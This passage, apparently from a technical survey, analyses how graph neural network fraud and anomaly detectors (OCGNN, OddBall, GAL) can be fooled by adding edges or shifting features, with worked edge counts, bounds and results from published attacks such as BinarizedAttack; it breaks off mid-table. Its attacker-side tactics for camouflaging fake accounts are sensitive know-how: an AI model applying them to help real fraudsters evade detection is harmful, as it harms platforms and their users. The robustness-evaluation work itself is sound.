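An account with few connections is therefore better cover than a well-connected one with the same features. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* to rank candidate edges, multiplying the weight each edge would have by a measure of how dissimilar its two ends are. One of Bayram and Cordy's attacks links to the ten legitimate nodes with the highest degree, so it may be a mild test for a one-layer GCN.

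An older experiment with injected nodes, in *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018), fits this pattern. Under attack, a GCN with these weights was less accurate than one with plain averaging when each fake node had about 5 edges, but more accurate when each had 60 to 75.

### Sum, max and median

The next table applies other aggregation functions to the same five vectors at 3. The sum is scaled by ⅕ so that it also starts at distance 3.

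| Aggregation | New neighbours at the centre | New neighbours 2 units beyond it | Shift of own feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Sum, scaled by ⅕ | Impossible | 5 | 10 |
| Max | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Median | 6 | 5 | Impossible |

With sum aggregation, adding neighbours doesn't dilute the contributions of existing ones. A neighbour at the centre contributes zero, and any other neighbour moves the embedding by an amount that doesn't depend on the target's degree.

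The max looks safest only because the target lies above the centre. If all five vectors lay at −3, a single new neighbour at the centre would raise the maximum to 0 and hide the target. A trained layer has many dimensions, and fraud may raise some values and lower others. Hiding the target may therefore be easy in some dimensions and impossible in others.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, compared mean and max aggregation on sets of vectors rather than graphs. Adding one extreme point to each 3D shape lowered accuracy by 20.1 percentage points with max and 2.0 with mean. Adding a little noise to every word vector in film reviews lowered it by 4.8 with max and 13.6 with mean. Max is therefore more sensitive to a single unusual neighbour, while mean is more sensitive to small changes in all neighbours.

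Chen and colleagues recommend the median because it has a high breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push the output arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is one half, whereas a single bad input can push a mean arbitrarily far. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) prove that their Soft Medoid, an average that gives little weight to vectors far from the rest, also has a breakdown point of one half.

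A high breakdown point is of limited use against camouflage because it protects against extreme neighbours, and an attacker who wants to look normal can use ordinary ones. In the example, six added neighbours at the centre are enough to defeat the median because they outnumber the original five, whereas defeating the mean takes ten. Attackers can also adapt to a robust aggregator. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that successful attacks on a network with a similar aggregator, the Soft Median, linked nodes of the same class more often than attacks on an ordinary GCN did.

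### Two layers

Now give the detector a second layer. Suppose the target and its four neighbours form a ring of accomplices, all at 3 and all connected to each other, and the attacker links the target to $k$ honest accounts at the centre. After the first layer, the target's vector has fallen to $15/(5+k)$, while the accomplices stay at 3. Each honest account has moved slightly towards the target, to $3/q$, where $q$ counts that account, the target and its other neighbours. The target's final distance is

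$$\frac{1}{5+k}\left(\frac{15}{5+k} + 12 + \frac{3k}{q}\right)$$

Nine edges now suffice instead of ten if the honest accounts have many neighbours ($q=100$), but the attacker needs twelve if they have few ($q=10$). Well-connected accounts are better cover here because one suspicious neighbour barely changes their embeddings. In a two-layer GCN, they also have lower weight, which makes them less effective as cover, so the attacker has to calculate which effect is stronger.

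The attacker could also leave the target's own edges alone and disguise its four accomplices, which would take 25 new edges each, or 100 in total. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, in their linear network, changing the target's own edges does more damage than changing edges further away. Indirect edits are mainly useful when the operator watches the target closely.

### Nonlinear layers

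A trained layer also multiplies the average by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a nonlinear function. The embedding's exact position is then hard to work out by hand, but it is easy to limit how far it can move. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant is 1. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value, written $\|W\|$. With one layer of mean aggregation, this gives

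$$\|h'-h\| \ \le\ \|W\|\,\frac{k}{d+1+k}\,R$$

where $R$ is the largest distance from the old average of the features to any neighbour the attacker could add. If the right-hand side is smaller than $D-r$, adding $k$ edges can't hide the target.

In the example, $R=5$, the distance from 3 to −2. With $\|W\|=1$, three edges move the embedding by at most 1.875, which is less than the required 2. Three edges are therefore not enough, in agreement with the exact count. If $\|W\|=2$ and the other numbers stay the same, the bound shows only that one edge is not enough. The attacker may still need more than two, because the bound assumes that $W$ stretches this movement by the maximum factor, $\|W\|$.

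For two layers, the second average changes both because new neighbours join it and because the target's own first-layer vector has moved:

$$\|\Delta h^{(2)}\| \le \|W_2\|\left(\frac{k}{d+1+k}R_1 + \frac{1}{d+1+k}\cdot\|W_1\|\frac{k}{d+1+k}R_0\right)$$

$R_0$ is the $R$ defined earlier. $R_1$ is the corresponding quantity for first-layer vectors, where the new neighbours' vectors are calculated after the attack. This version covers only edges added to the target.

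If the attacker changes only features, an account's influence on the target shrinks with each step between them. *Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) bounds this influence using powers of the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$, whose entries are the weights a GCN gives to neighbours. For a node $u$ two steps from the target $v$, the bound per unit of feature change is $(\alpha\beta)^2(\hat A^2)_{vu}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the largest factors by which the layer's update and aggregation steps can stretch a change. If every node has four neighbours and only one path joins $u$ and $v$, $(\hat A^2)_{vu}$ is 1/25. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also 1, a feature shift of 10 units moves the target's embedding by at most 0.4.

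Removing a network's nonlinear functions doesn't always give a valid upper limit on how far its output can move. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) uses this shortcut, so that a feature change $\Delta X$ moves the output by $\hat A^L \Delta X W$, where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. The paper states that the largest movement in this simplified network is an upper limit for the real one. This fails when the weights of successive layers cancel. Suppose the first layer computes $x$ and $-x$, and the second adds them. Without the nonlinear function the output is always 0, but with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is $|x|$. Multiplying the norms of the individual weight matrices, $\|W_1\|\|W_2\|$, avoids the problem.

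### Bounds for a whole graph

Most published bounds limit the combined movement of all embeddings, which makes them loose for a single target. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, derive one for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which use sum aggregation. With $L$ similar layers, it is

$$\|\Delta H\|_F \le \delta\, L\, \lambda^L q^{L-1}\, \|X\|_F$$

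The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, $\lambda$ limits how much one layer's weights can stretch their input, and $q$ is the largest degree plus one. The size of the edit, $\delta$, is the largest singular value of the change in the adjacency matrix. For $k$ edges added to one target, $\delta$ equals $\sqrt{k}$.

In a one-layer GIN with $\lambda=1$, an attacker who adds four neighbours at −2 to the example's target moves the target by 8. If the site also has 10,000 other accounts, each 1 unit from the centre, $\|X\|_F$ is about 100 and the bound on the movement is 200. The bound is 15.6 when calculated on only the nine accounts involved. An evaluator should therefore calculate such a bound using only the part of the graph that can reach the target.

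Gany and colleagues also compare their bound with a trivial one, which limits the distance between the outputs of any two graphs with the same features and maximum degree. Their bound is smaller only if $\delta < 2q/L$. On Cora, where the largest degree is 168, it was at most 0.31 times the trivial bound in all tests with up to eight layers. On MUTAG, a set of molecules with a largest degree of 3, it was useless at eight layers. For a graph attention network, their bound never beats the trivial one, because it assumes that a new neighbour receives all the attention, even when only one edge changes.

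A small $\delta$ doesn't mean an attack is harmless either. Gany and colleagues deleted 10% of Cora's edges in two ways. An attack designed to change predictions gave a $\delta$ of 3.77, while random deletion gave 4.23.

Other bounds rely on conditions that fraud graphs often don't meet. *ASEHybrid* (2026) limits the change in the normalised adjacency matrix to $CK/d_{\min}$ after $K$ edge edits, where $C$ is a constant and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest node degree, counting each node as its own neighbour. It assumes that the largest degree is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, but a review site has both isolated accounts and very popular ones. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) gives a bound for GINs under feature attacks that has a different problem. It stays above zero even when no feature changes, so it can't certify small changes.

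### Where the simple estimate goes wrong

The edge counts from the one-layer formula depend on assumptions that may not hold for a trained detector or a real attacker. If a count is too high, the detector looks safer than it is.

| Assumption | What may happen instead | Estimated number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| No available neighbour lies more than 2 units beyond the centre | Some of the thousands of accounts lie much further out | Too high |
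| The attacker only adds edges | The attacker also changes features or deletes edges | Too high |
| The detector stays fixed | Retraining on the edited graph widens the normal region | Too high |
| Suitable neighbours are within reach and directly opposite the target | The attacker can reach only less useful ones | Too low |
| The node's own vector counts as much as each neighbour's | The network gives it a larger, fixed weight | Too low, while the estimated feature shift is too high |
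| New neighbours keep their vectors | In a two-layer network, the target pulls them towards itself | Too low |
| The layer is linear | A nonlinear function removes some movements and spares others | Either |

The formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of edges an attack needs. For a node with 12 neighbours, it gives nine edges when $D=3$, $r=1$ and $a=2$. Yet Chen and colleagues found a node with 12 neighbours in Cora whose predicted class could be changed with a single edge, although every node within two steps of it had the same class. For a node with one neighbour, the formula gives two edges, or four if the new neighbours lie at the centre. Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora-ML and found that the median node with one neighbour withstood more than ten edge changes.

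The values of $D$, $r$ and $a$ in these comparisons are illustrative, and the two studies tested classifiers, which have a decision boundary instead of an alarm radius. Chen and colleagues could test every one-edge change, but testing every set of ten edges is infeasible, so larger counts may overstate robustness. An evaluator can use the formula to choose which budgets to test, starting with one edge and going well past the calculated number.

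## Why distance from normality is a weak test

A distance-based detector scores a node by how far its embedding lies from a centre, cluster or fitted curve of normal nodes. The calculations so far took the normal centre and the alarm radius as given, but training determines both, along with the weights that produce the embeddings. Several weaknesses come from how it does this.

### How OCGNN learns a sphere

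Wang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *One-Class Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection in Attributed Networks*, train a detector called OCGNN to enclose normal nodes in a small sphere. It starts with $K$ nodes known to be normal. A GNN with random weights computes their embeddings, and the average of these becomes the centre $c$, which stays fixed from then on. Training then looks for weights $W$ and a radius $r$ that minimise

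$$\frac{1}{\beta K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\|h_i-c\|^2-r^2\right]^+ + r^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\|W^{(l)}\|^2$$

Here $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the first term penalises only nodes outside the sphere. The second term keeps the sphere small. The third keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

$\beta$ controls how many normal nodes may lie outside the sphere. With $K=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, lowering $r^2$ by 1 reduces the second term by 1 and adds 1/100 to the first for every node already outside. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the loss until 100 nodes, or 10%, lie outside. In practice, the algorithm trains the weights for a few rounds, sets $r^2$ to the 90th percentile of the squared distances, and repeats. Wang and colleagues note that a sphere enclosing every training node would be too large to detect outliers.

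A node's score is $\|h_i-c\|^2-r^2$, and a positive score raises an alarm. The target in the earlier example is at distance 3 from the centre of a sphere with radius 1, so its score is 8.

Wang and colleagues tested OCGNN on citation networks, where papers on one topic counted as normal and papers on other topics as anomalies. Their robustness tests varied the number and width of the layers but did not alter the graph. No one appears to have published a budgeted attack on OCGNN or a similar sphere-based graph detector. The closest is BETA, the attack on sensor networks, which Xaviar and Ardakanian report lowered the F1 scores of GNN-based detectors by up to 39.16% without touching the target sensor. The case against sphere-based detection therefore rests mostly on how its objective works, and parts of that case are stronger than others.

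### A target that is easy to aim at

The score falls steadily as an embedding approaches the centre, so an attacker with full knowledge can follow its gradient. In the example, where the detector averages five vectors, shifting the target's own feature by 1 unit moves the embedding from 3 to 2.8 and lowers the score from 8 to 6.84.

If the network is linear and the attacker changes only features, the score is a convex function of those changes. A downhill search then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the attacker finds the best attack within the budget. This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear networks, and an attacker who edits edges still has to choose which ones to flip, since each edge must be added or removed entirely.

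Distance-based detectors and classifiers trained on fraud labels both produce smooth scores with gradients, and most published attacks on GNNs target classifiers. But an outsider can more easily guess how to lower a distance. The normal region lies where most honest accounts are, so a fraudster who knows nothing about the weights can copy a typical customer. A classifier's boundary is harder to guess because it depends on which features separated the labelled frauds from everyone else.

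### Two neighbourhoods with the same score

Two accounts on the review site each have four neighbours. The honest one shares products with customers whose accounts are of similar age. The fake one shares products with three long-standing customers and one accomplice who joined this week.

| Account | Own newness | Neighbours' newness | Mean of all five | Newest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
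| Fake | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A one-layer GNN that averages these features gets 0.3 for both accounts. The weights, centre and radius are applied after the averaging, so no choice of them can give the accounts different scores. Sum aggregation fails in the same way because both accounts have four neighbours. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled frauds would also fail if it used the same layer. The problem is the aggregation, so replacing the distance with another score wouldn't fix it.

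Transforming each neighbour's feature before averaging can preserve the difference. If the layer first computes how far each neighbour's newness exceeds 0.5, the average is 0 for the honest account's neighbours and 0.1 for the fake account's. One version of OCGNN uses GraphSAGE, a GNN that can transform neighbours' vectors this way before pooling them. On the Citeseer citation network, that version reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.628 for the version with a GCN, which takes a weighted sum. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the transformation may explain only part of the gap.

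Scoring by distance from the centre gives all equally distant embeddings the same score, even when the GNN has separated them. Suppose one dimension of the embedding reflects how new an account is and another reflects how often it shares a payment card with strangers. An account that deviates by 0.8 only in the first dimension gets the same score as one that deviates by 0.8 only in the second, although the latter account is much more suspicious.

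### Training without examples of fraud

A network could correct for this by giving more weight to the shared cards, but the one-class objective does not reward this. The objective penalises normal nodes outside the sphere but not fraudulent nodes inside it.

Suppose a feature is 1 for accounts that share a card with a banned account and 0 for everyone else, and that no account in or near the training set has a 1. The feature then never affects the first term of the objective. Only the third term acts on its weight, pushing it towards zero. If training stops early, the weight may stay near its random starting value. The detector might still flag accounts with a 1, but only if that value happens to be large enough.

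Camouflage can make this worse. OCGNN's objective includes only normal nodes, but the GNN computes their embeddings from the whole graph. In the charger example, the six honest customers have the disguised account as a neighbour, so some of its card-sharing feature reaches their embeddings. If this puts them outside the sphere, training lowers the weight on that feature to bring them back in. The attacker's edges then help make the detector less sensitive to card sharing, even though every training label is correct.

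A fraudster will still stand out without any labels if they deviate on a feature that honest accounts agree on closely and the network weights substantially. But the published results for OCGNN benefited from labelled anomalies. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings and decided when to stop training partly by the AUROC on a validation set in which half the nodes were anomalies, and an operator with no labelled frauds can't do the same.

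### Varied customers and collapsed embeddings

Honest behaviour is rarely uniform. Suppose half of a site's honest customers are long-standing, with embeddings near 0.1, and half joined recently, with embeddings near 0.7. A sphere that encloses both groups has its centre at 0.4 and a radius of 0.3, so the detector treats everything from 0.1 to 0.7 as normal. In the charger example, one layer moved the disguised account from 0.9 to 0.64, which is inside this range, so the account escapes detection after a single review. A detector fitted only to the long-standing customers, with a radius of 0.2, would still flag the account after two layers moved it to 0.53.

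If recent customers make up only 5% of the total, the objective can leave all of them outside the sphere, and they become false alarms. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Use Graph Data in the Wild*, describe this problem in financial networks, where a model learns the habits of frequent traders and flags legitimate customers who trade rarely. They continue training the model on graphs from other sources that show more kinds of normal behaviour. Across six datasets, this raised AUROC by an average of 18% over the best competing methods. However, these datasets contained no optimised attacks, and a detector that accepts more kinds of behaviour may also give an attacker more to imitate.

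Using a single sphere also leaves out context. Qiao and colleagues point out that the same node can be normal in one part of a graph and anomalous in another. An account that looks like a new customer is normal among other new customers but odd in a group of people who have known each other for years. Giving each community its own centre narrows the normal region, but if the score is the distance to the nearest centre, the attacker can target whichever centre is easiest to reach.

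The opposite problem is that the region can shrink to a single point. If the network maps every node to $c$, all distances are zero, the radius can be zero, and only the penalty on the weights remains in the loss. A bias term, a constant added to a layer's output, makes this easy because training can set the last layer's weights to zero and its bias to $c$.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, describe how Deep SVDD, a similar detector for data without edges, avoids such a collapse. Deep SVDD has no bias terms, uses activation functions with no upper limit, and never places the centre where a network with all-zero weights would put every input. Li and colleagues object that omitting bias terms may worsen the learned features. On a graph, a feature with the same value for every node can act as a bias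 under mean aggregation, so a designer would have to remove it too.

Complete collapse is easy to notice because every node gets the same score, but partial collapse can be mistaken for progress. If training halves the distances between all embeddings, the radius halves and the loss falls, but the fraudulent nodes are also half as far from the centre. A small radius therefore doesn't show that a detector is strict. An evaluator should check how far known anomalies lie from the centre relative to the radius.

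### When the training data contain the attack

OCGNN needs someone to pick out normal nodes for training. Cao and colleagues instead apply a similar objective to all nodes, without labels, and use the average of their embeddings as the centre, so fraudulent accounts affect what counts as normal.

A few fake accounts hardly move the centre of a large site. Ten fake accounts at distance 3 from the average of 10,000 honest accounts shift that average by only 0.003. But if the detector computes a separate centre for a community of 90 honest accounts, the same ten shift it by 0.3.

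The radius is more vulnerable to fake nodes. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, so that 10% of the training nodes may lie outside the sphere. If fakes outside the sphere make up 5% of the training nodes, they fill half of that allowance, and the sphere grows until it covers about 95% of honest nodes instead of 90%. If more than 10% of the nodes are fakes, some of them must be inside. In YelpChi, 14.5% of reviews are anomalous, so a sphere fitted to all the reviews with this $\beta$ would enclose at least 31% of the anomalies, even if every anomaly were farther from the center than every normal review.

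Fakes affect the weights most of all. In OCGNN's objective, nodes inside the sphere contribute nothing to the first term, so only nodes outside it are pulled towards the centre, and the pull grows with their distance. Fakes that make up 5% of all nodes can be half of the nodes outside the sphere, and can account for more than half of the total pull if they lie farthest out. The network then learns to place fakes inside the sphere when it should keep them outside.

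Detectors that don't use spheres can have the same problem. OddBall, an older detector, measures distance from a fitted regression line, and anomalies influence where that line falls. Li and colleagues found that their own one-class detector, TCCM, became less accurate as the share of anomalies in its training data rose.

### When the margin is large enough

Distance does work when the target starts far enough outside the sphere. If a trained detector stays fixed, no attack within the budget can succeed when

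$$\|h-c\|-r \ >\ \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)}\|h'-h\|$$

The left side is the margin, and the right side is the farthest the embedding can move within the budget. The earlier displacement bounds give an upper limit on this distance. The condition no longer applies if the operator retrains the detector on the edited graph, because the centre, radius and weights may all change.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate the budget an attack needs. If a node has margin $m$ and each unit of budget moves its representation $\kappa$ towards the boundary, the attacker needs about $m/\kappa$ units. With a margin of 2 and a movement of 0.5 per edge, that is four edges. The estimate assumes that every edge has the same effect, so it becomes less accurate as the number of edges grows.

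Their experiments also show that a model's accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to its robustness. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy above chance and the success of attacks on the input was 0.01. The correlation for $\kappa$ was 0.72, partly because the researchers calculated $\kappa$ from the results of the same attacks. The models were not anomaly detectors, but an evaluator has no reason to assume that a detector with a high AUROC on clean data has a large margin.

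TCCM, which works on records without edges, such as rows in a table, guarantees that an anomalous record stays above the detection threshold if the change to it is small enough relative to its margin. Its network $f$ learns to output $-z$ for every normal record $z$, so that the two cancel, and the anomaly score is $\|f(z)+z\|$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, changing a record by a distance $\delta$ moves $f(z)$ by at most $L\delta$ and $z$ itself by $\delta$, so the score changes by at most $(L+1)\delta$. With $L=1$, a record whose score is 3 above the threshold stays above it under any change smaller than 1.5.

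Li and colleagues also attacked TCCM on synthetic data, in which normal records and anomalies came from separate Gaussian clusters. The attack used gradients to lower the anomalies' scores and could change each feature by up to 0.1 in the mildest test and up to 3.0 in the strongest. AUROC stayed at 1.0 in every test, so every anomaly still scored above every normal record.

This result depends on how far apart the clusters were. An attacker who can make an anomaly identical to a normal record defeats any detector, so either the clusters were too far apart for the attacker to do this, or the search failed to find the changes that would have worked. Fraudsters who already resemble honest customers have a much smaller gap to close. On a graph, the attacker can also change the input to the score by adding neighbours, so the guarantee would have to include a limit on how far added neighbours can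 move that input.

TCCM also did well on real data. On 15 medium-sized tabular datasets, its average rank among about 45 detectors was 6.6 by area under the precision-recall curve. Deep SVDD, which fits a sphere around normal data, had an average rank of 27 with its default settings. These tests had no attacker, so camouflage attacks can't explain Deep SVDD's weak results.

### Flagging nodes that look too normal

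An attacker who only minimises a node's distance from the centre can overshoot. Suppose embeddings have 64 dimensions and honest nodes vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 1. Their typical distance from the centre is then 8, and nearly all of them lie between 6 and 10. A node at distance 2 is closer to the centre than almost any honest node, so a detector could flag it with a two-sided test, which raises an alarm at unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones.

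Kumar and Mishra tried such a test on graph foundation models, which map graphs from many fields into one shared representation before making predictions. An attacker wants these models to misclassify nodes or wrongly predict edges, and the test serves as a separate alarm for attacked inputs. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between an input's representation and the centre of clean representations. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little.

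The table shows how well the alarm separated attacked from clean inputs. In the last column, the attack also included a penalty for distance from the clean data, and the test was two-sided. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which clean representations vary.

| Model | Effective dimension | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, attack with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
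| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

ZeroG's result in the last column is odd, because the penalty meant to hide the attack made it easier to detect. The penalty probably pushed representations closer to the centre than the typical distance. An attacker who aimed for the typical distance would avoid this, so the last column may make the test look better than it is.

A test that compares nodes with individual classes missed an attack on GFT that the two-sided test caught. The attack moved a node's representation into the region typical of a wrong class and removed 66% of the correct predictions. Two tests designed for GFT's internal codes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.54. The two-sided test, which used one distribution for all classes together, had an AUROC of 0.85. However, Kumar and Mishra changed GFT's internal representation directly and had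 no way of producing the same change by editing a graph, so a real attacker may not be able to do as much.

Their attackers also faced a trade-off that fraudsters don't. On GraphAny, the best-hidden attack reduced the alarm's AUROC to 0.54, close to chance, but it removed only 12% of correct predictions instead of 37%. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction has to leave the representation unusual enough to cause one. A fraudster facing a distance-based detector needs only a normal score, and the only constraint is what the fraud itself requires, such as keeping the paid kettle review online.

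A fraudster who knows about the two-sided test can therefore stop in the middle of the normal range. In the example with the target at distance 3 and four neighbours, suppose the detector flags distances above 1 and below 0.2. Adding 10 neighbours at the centre brings the target to 1, and adding 70 brings it to 0.2. Any number from 10 to 70 hides the target, so the lower threshold catches only an attacker who adds more than 70.

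## Testing with edge edits

In the last example, any ten honest accounts at the centre could hide the target. Real accounts differ, so a test has to search for the edges that lower the target's score most. The earliest searches, from 2021 to 2023, attacked detectors that the operator refits on the edited graph, while the main tests from 2026 attack GNNs that stay fixed.

### Why the best edits are hard to find

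A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and there are about $10^{180}$ ways to choose 40 of them to flip. That is too many to check, and there is probably no shortcut that works on every graph. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Waniek and colleagues, 2023) proves that hiding targets from one family of detectors is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

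For undirected graphs, the proof turns the attack into a search for a clique, a group of nodes that all share edges with each other. It uses a graph in which nodes with fewer edges get higher anomaly scores. The attacker can only delete edges, and the target escapes once $k$ other nodes have fewer edges than it does. Each of these nodes has to lose $k-1$ edges, but the budget is only $k(k-1)/2$ deletions. Every deletion must therefore remove an edge between two of the $k$ nodes, which is possible only if they form a clique. The attack is thus at least as hard as finding a clique of a given size, which is known to be hard. This doesn't protect an operator, because the proof concerns the worst cases and an attacker only needs edits that are good enough.

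Unsupervised detectors add a second difficulty, because the operator fits them to the edited graph and each edit therefore also changes their standard of what is normal. If $T$ is the set of targets, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss and $B$ the edge budget, the attacker has to solve

$$\min_{A'} \sum_{v \in T} s_{\theta^*}(v; A') \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; A'), \quad \tfrac12\|A'-A\|_0 \le B$$

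This is a two-level problem because the attacker has to retrain the detector to evaluate each candidate graph. If training takes one minute, comparing all 499,500 single edge flips takes almost a year.

A fixed linear detector is much easier to attack. For a given number of additions and deletions, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim add the neighbours that contribute least to the fraud score and delete the accomplices that contribute most. That leaves only the division of the budget among edge types, which their program optimizes exactly.

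### How OddBall scores a node

OddBall, a 2010 detector that isn't a GNN, is simple enough to show how an attacker can get round the retraining. It uses a node's egonet, which consists of the node, its neighbours and all edges among them. Let $N_i$ be the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $E_i$ the number of edges in its egonet. Then $E_i$ equals $N_i$ plus the number of pairs of neighbours joined by an edge.

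In many networks, $E_i$ grows roughly as a power of $N_i$, with an exponent between 1 and 2. If none of a node's neighbours know each other, the egonet is a star and $E_i = N_i$. If they all do, it is a clique and $E_i = N_i(N_i+1)/2$. OddBall fits a line to the logarithms, $\ln E_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N_i$, which gives an expected number of edges $\hat E_i = e^{\beta_0}N_i^{\beta_1}$. The anomaly score grows with the distance from this line:

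$$S_i = \frac{\max(E_i, \hat E_i)}{\min(E_i, \hat E_i)}\,\ln\!\left(|E_i - \hat E_i| + 1\right)$$

Suppose the fitted line gives $\hat E = N^{1.5}$, and a fake account on a social network has befriended nine people who don't know each other.

| Edit | Neighbours | Edges in egonet | Expected edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 27 | 8.8 |
| Add five edges among the neighbours | 9 | 14 | 27 | 5.1 |
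| Befriend one person who knows all nine | 10 | 19 | 31.6 | 4.3 |
| Drop five of the nine friends | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

Adding one well-chosen friend has a larger effect than adding five edges among the neighbours, which the fake account couldn't do anyway. The new friendship also adds an edge to the egonets of all nine neighbours, so the fitted line moves slightly.

Ordinary least squares gives a formula for $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ in terms of all the $N_i$ and $E_i$, which are computed from the adjacency matrix, so the attacker doesn't have to refit the line by trial and error. *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) puts this formula into the attacker's objective, which turns the two-level optimisation problem into a single-level one. To make the search easier, it minimises the sum of $(E_i - \hat E_i)^2$ over the targets and uses the real anomaly score only to measure the result.

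### Three ways to search for edits

The attacker still has to choose whole edges. Zhu, Lai and colleagues compared three methods that use the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes when an entry of the adjacency matrix changes slightly.

GradMaxSearch is a greedy method that flips the pair of nodes with the steepest gradient in the right direction, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It never flips a pair twice or leaves a node without edges. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they can be inaccurate for a flip, which changes an adjacency matrix entry from 0 to 1 or back. The method also can't undo an early choice that turns out badly.

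ContinuousA relaxes every entry to a value between 0 and 1, as described earlier, and at the end flips the $B$ pairs whose values changed most. But the best fractional graph may contain hundreds of edges with small values, and the few that remain after rounding may have little combined effect.

BinarizedAttack, the method that gives the study its name, keeps a soft value between 0 and 1 for each pair of nodes and flips the pair when the value reaches 0.5. It calculates the objective on the resulting graph, which contains only whole edges, then uses gradients to adjust the soft values. A pair whose value rises from 0.48 to 0.52 is flipped in the next round and can flip back later. A penalty on the soft values keeps the number of flips low. The researchers ran the search with several penalties and kept the best graph for each budget.

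### Results against OddBall

Zhu, Lai and colleagues tested the three methods on two synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes and on samples of about 1,000 nodes from three real networks. For each test they drew 10 or 30 targets from the 50 nodes with the highest anomaly scores, and repeated this five times. The attacker knew everything and could add or remove an edge between any two nodes in the graph.

| Graph | Edges | Neighbours of an average node | Edits per target |
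|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha (traders who trust each other) | 2,311 | 4.5 | about 4 |
| Blogcatalog (bloggers and followers) | 6,190 | 12.4 | about 5 |
| Wikivote (votes among Wikipedia users) | 4,860 | 9.6 | about 9 |

BinarizedAttack and the greedy search lowered the targets' total score by up to 90%, while ContinuousA had little effect in several cases. BinarizedAttack did best throughout, and its lead over the greedy search grew with the budget, reaching about 13% in one test.

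The budget was less than 2% of all edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30, which the researchers describe as very limited. It was large for the targets themselves, though, since on Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote the attacker made about as many edits per target as an average node has neighbours.

In Wikivote, adding edges lowered one node's anomaly score from 6.05 to 0.69, deleting edges lowered another's from 8.4 to 0.29, and doing both lowered a third's from 5.34 to 0.42. In each case, the edits turned a star or near-clique into an egonet of ordinary density. The study doesn't report how many targets fell below an alarm threshold, so a 90% reduction in score doesn't mean a 90% chance of escaping detection.

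Zhu, Lai and colleagues also replaced OddBall's ordinary regression with two robust methods. Huber regression gives distant points less influence on the fitted line, and RANSAC fits lines to random subsets of the points and keeps the one that fits the most points. Both weakened the attack only slightly, probably because they limit how far outliers can shift the line, whereas the attack mostly works by moving the targets towards it.

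### Whether the edits are noticeable

The researchers tested whether an operator might notice the attack by comparing $N_i$ and $E_i$ across the whole graph before and after it, using the largest budget and 30 targets. Their permutation test pools the values from both graphs, shuffles them into two groups many times, and calculates the share of shuffles in which the groups' averages differ by at least as much as the real ones. This share is the p-value, and a low one means that chance rarely produces such a difference.

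The p-values were between 0.56 and 0.75 for the number of neighbours and between 0.005 and 0.14 for the number of edges in the egonet. Zhu, Lai and colleagues call a difference significant only if its p-value is below 0.01, and one of the 15 tests on egonet edges meets that threshold. At the more common threshold of 0.05, ten of the 15 are significant, including every test on Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote.

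Neither result is strong evidence about a real operator. The test needs a clean copy of the graph for comparison, which an operator may not have. Like Nettack's degree test, it can also miss sudden changes in a few accounts.

### Transfer to GAL and ReFeX

An attacker may not know which detector the operator uses. Zhu, Lai and colleagues therefore tested edits planned against OddBall on two other detectors, GAL and ReFeX. GAL is a GNN whose training loss sets a wider margin for the rare anomalous class. ReFeX computes embeddings without a neural network. It starts from hand-made features, including $N_i$ and $E_i$, and repeatedly appends the sums and averages of the neighbours' values. In both cases, a small neural network turned the embedding into a probability that the node is anomalous.

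The targets were nodes that the detector had flagged on the clean graph.

| Detector | Graph | Edges changed | AUROC before | AUROC after | Fall in targets' anomaly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
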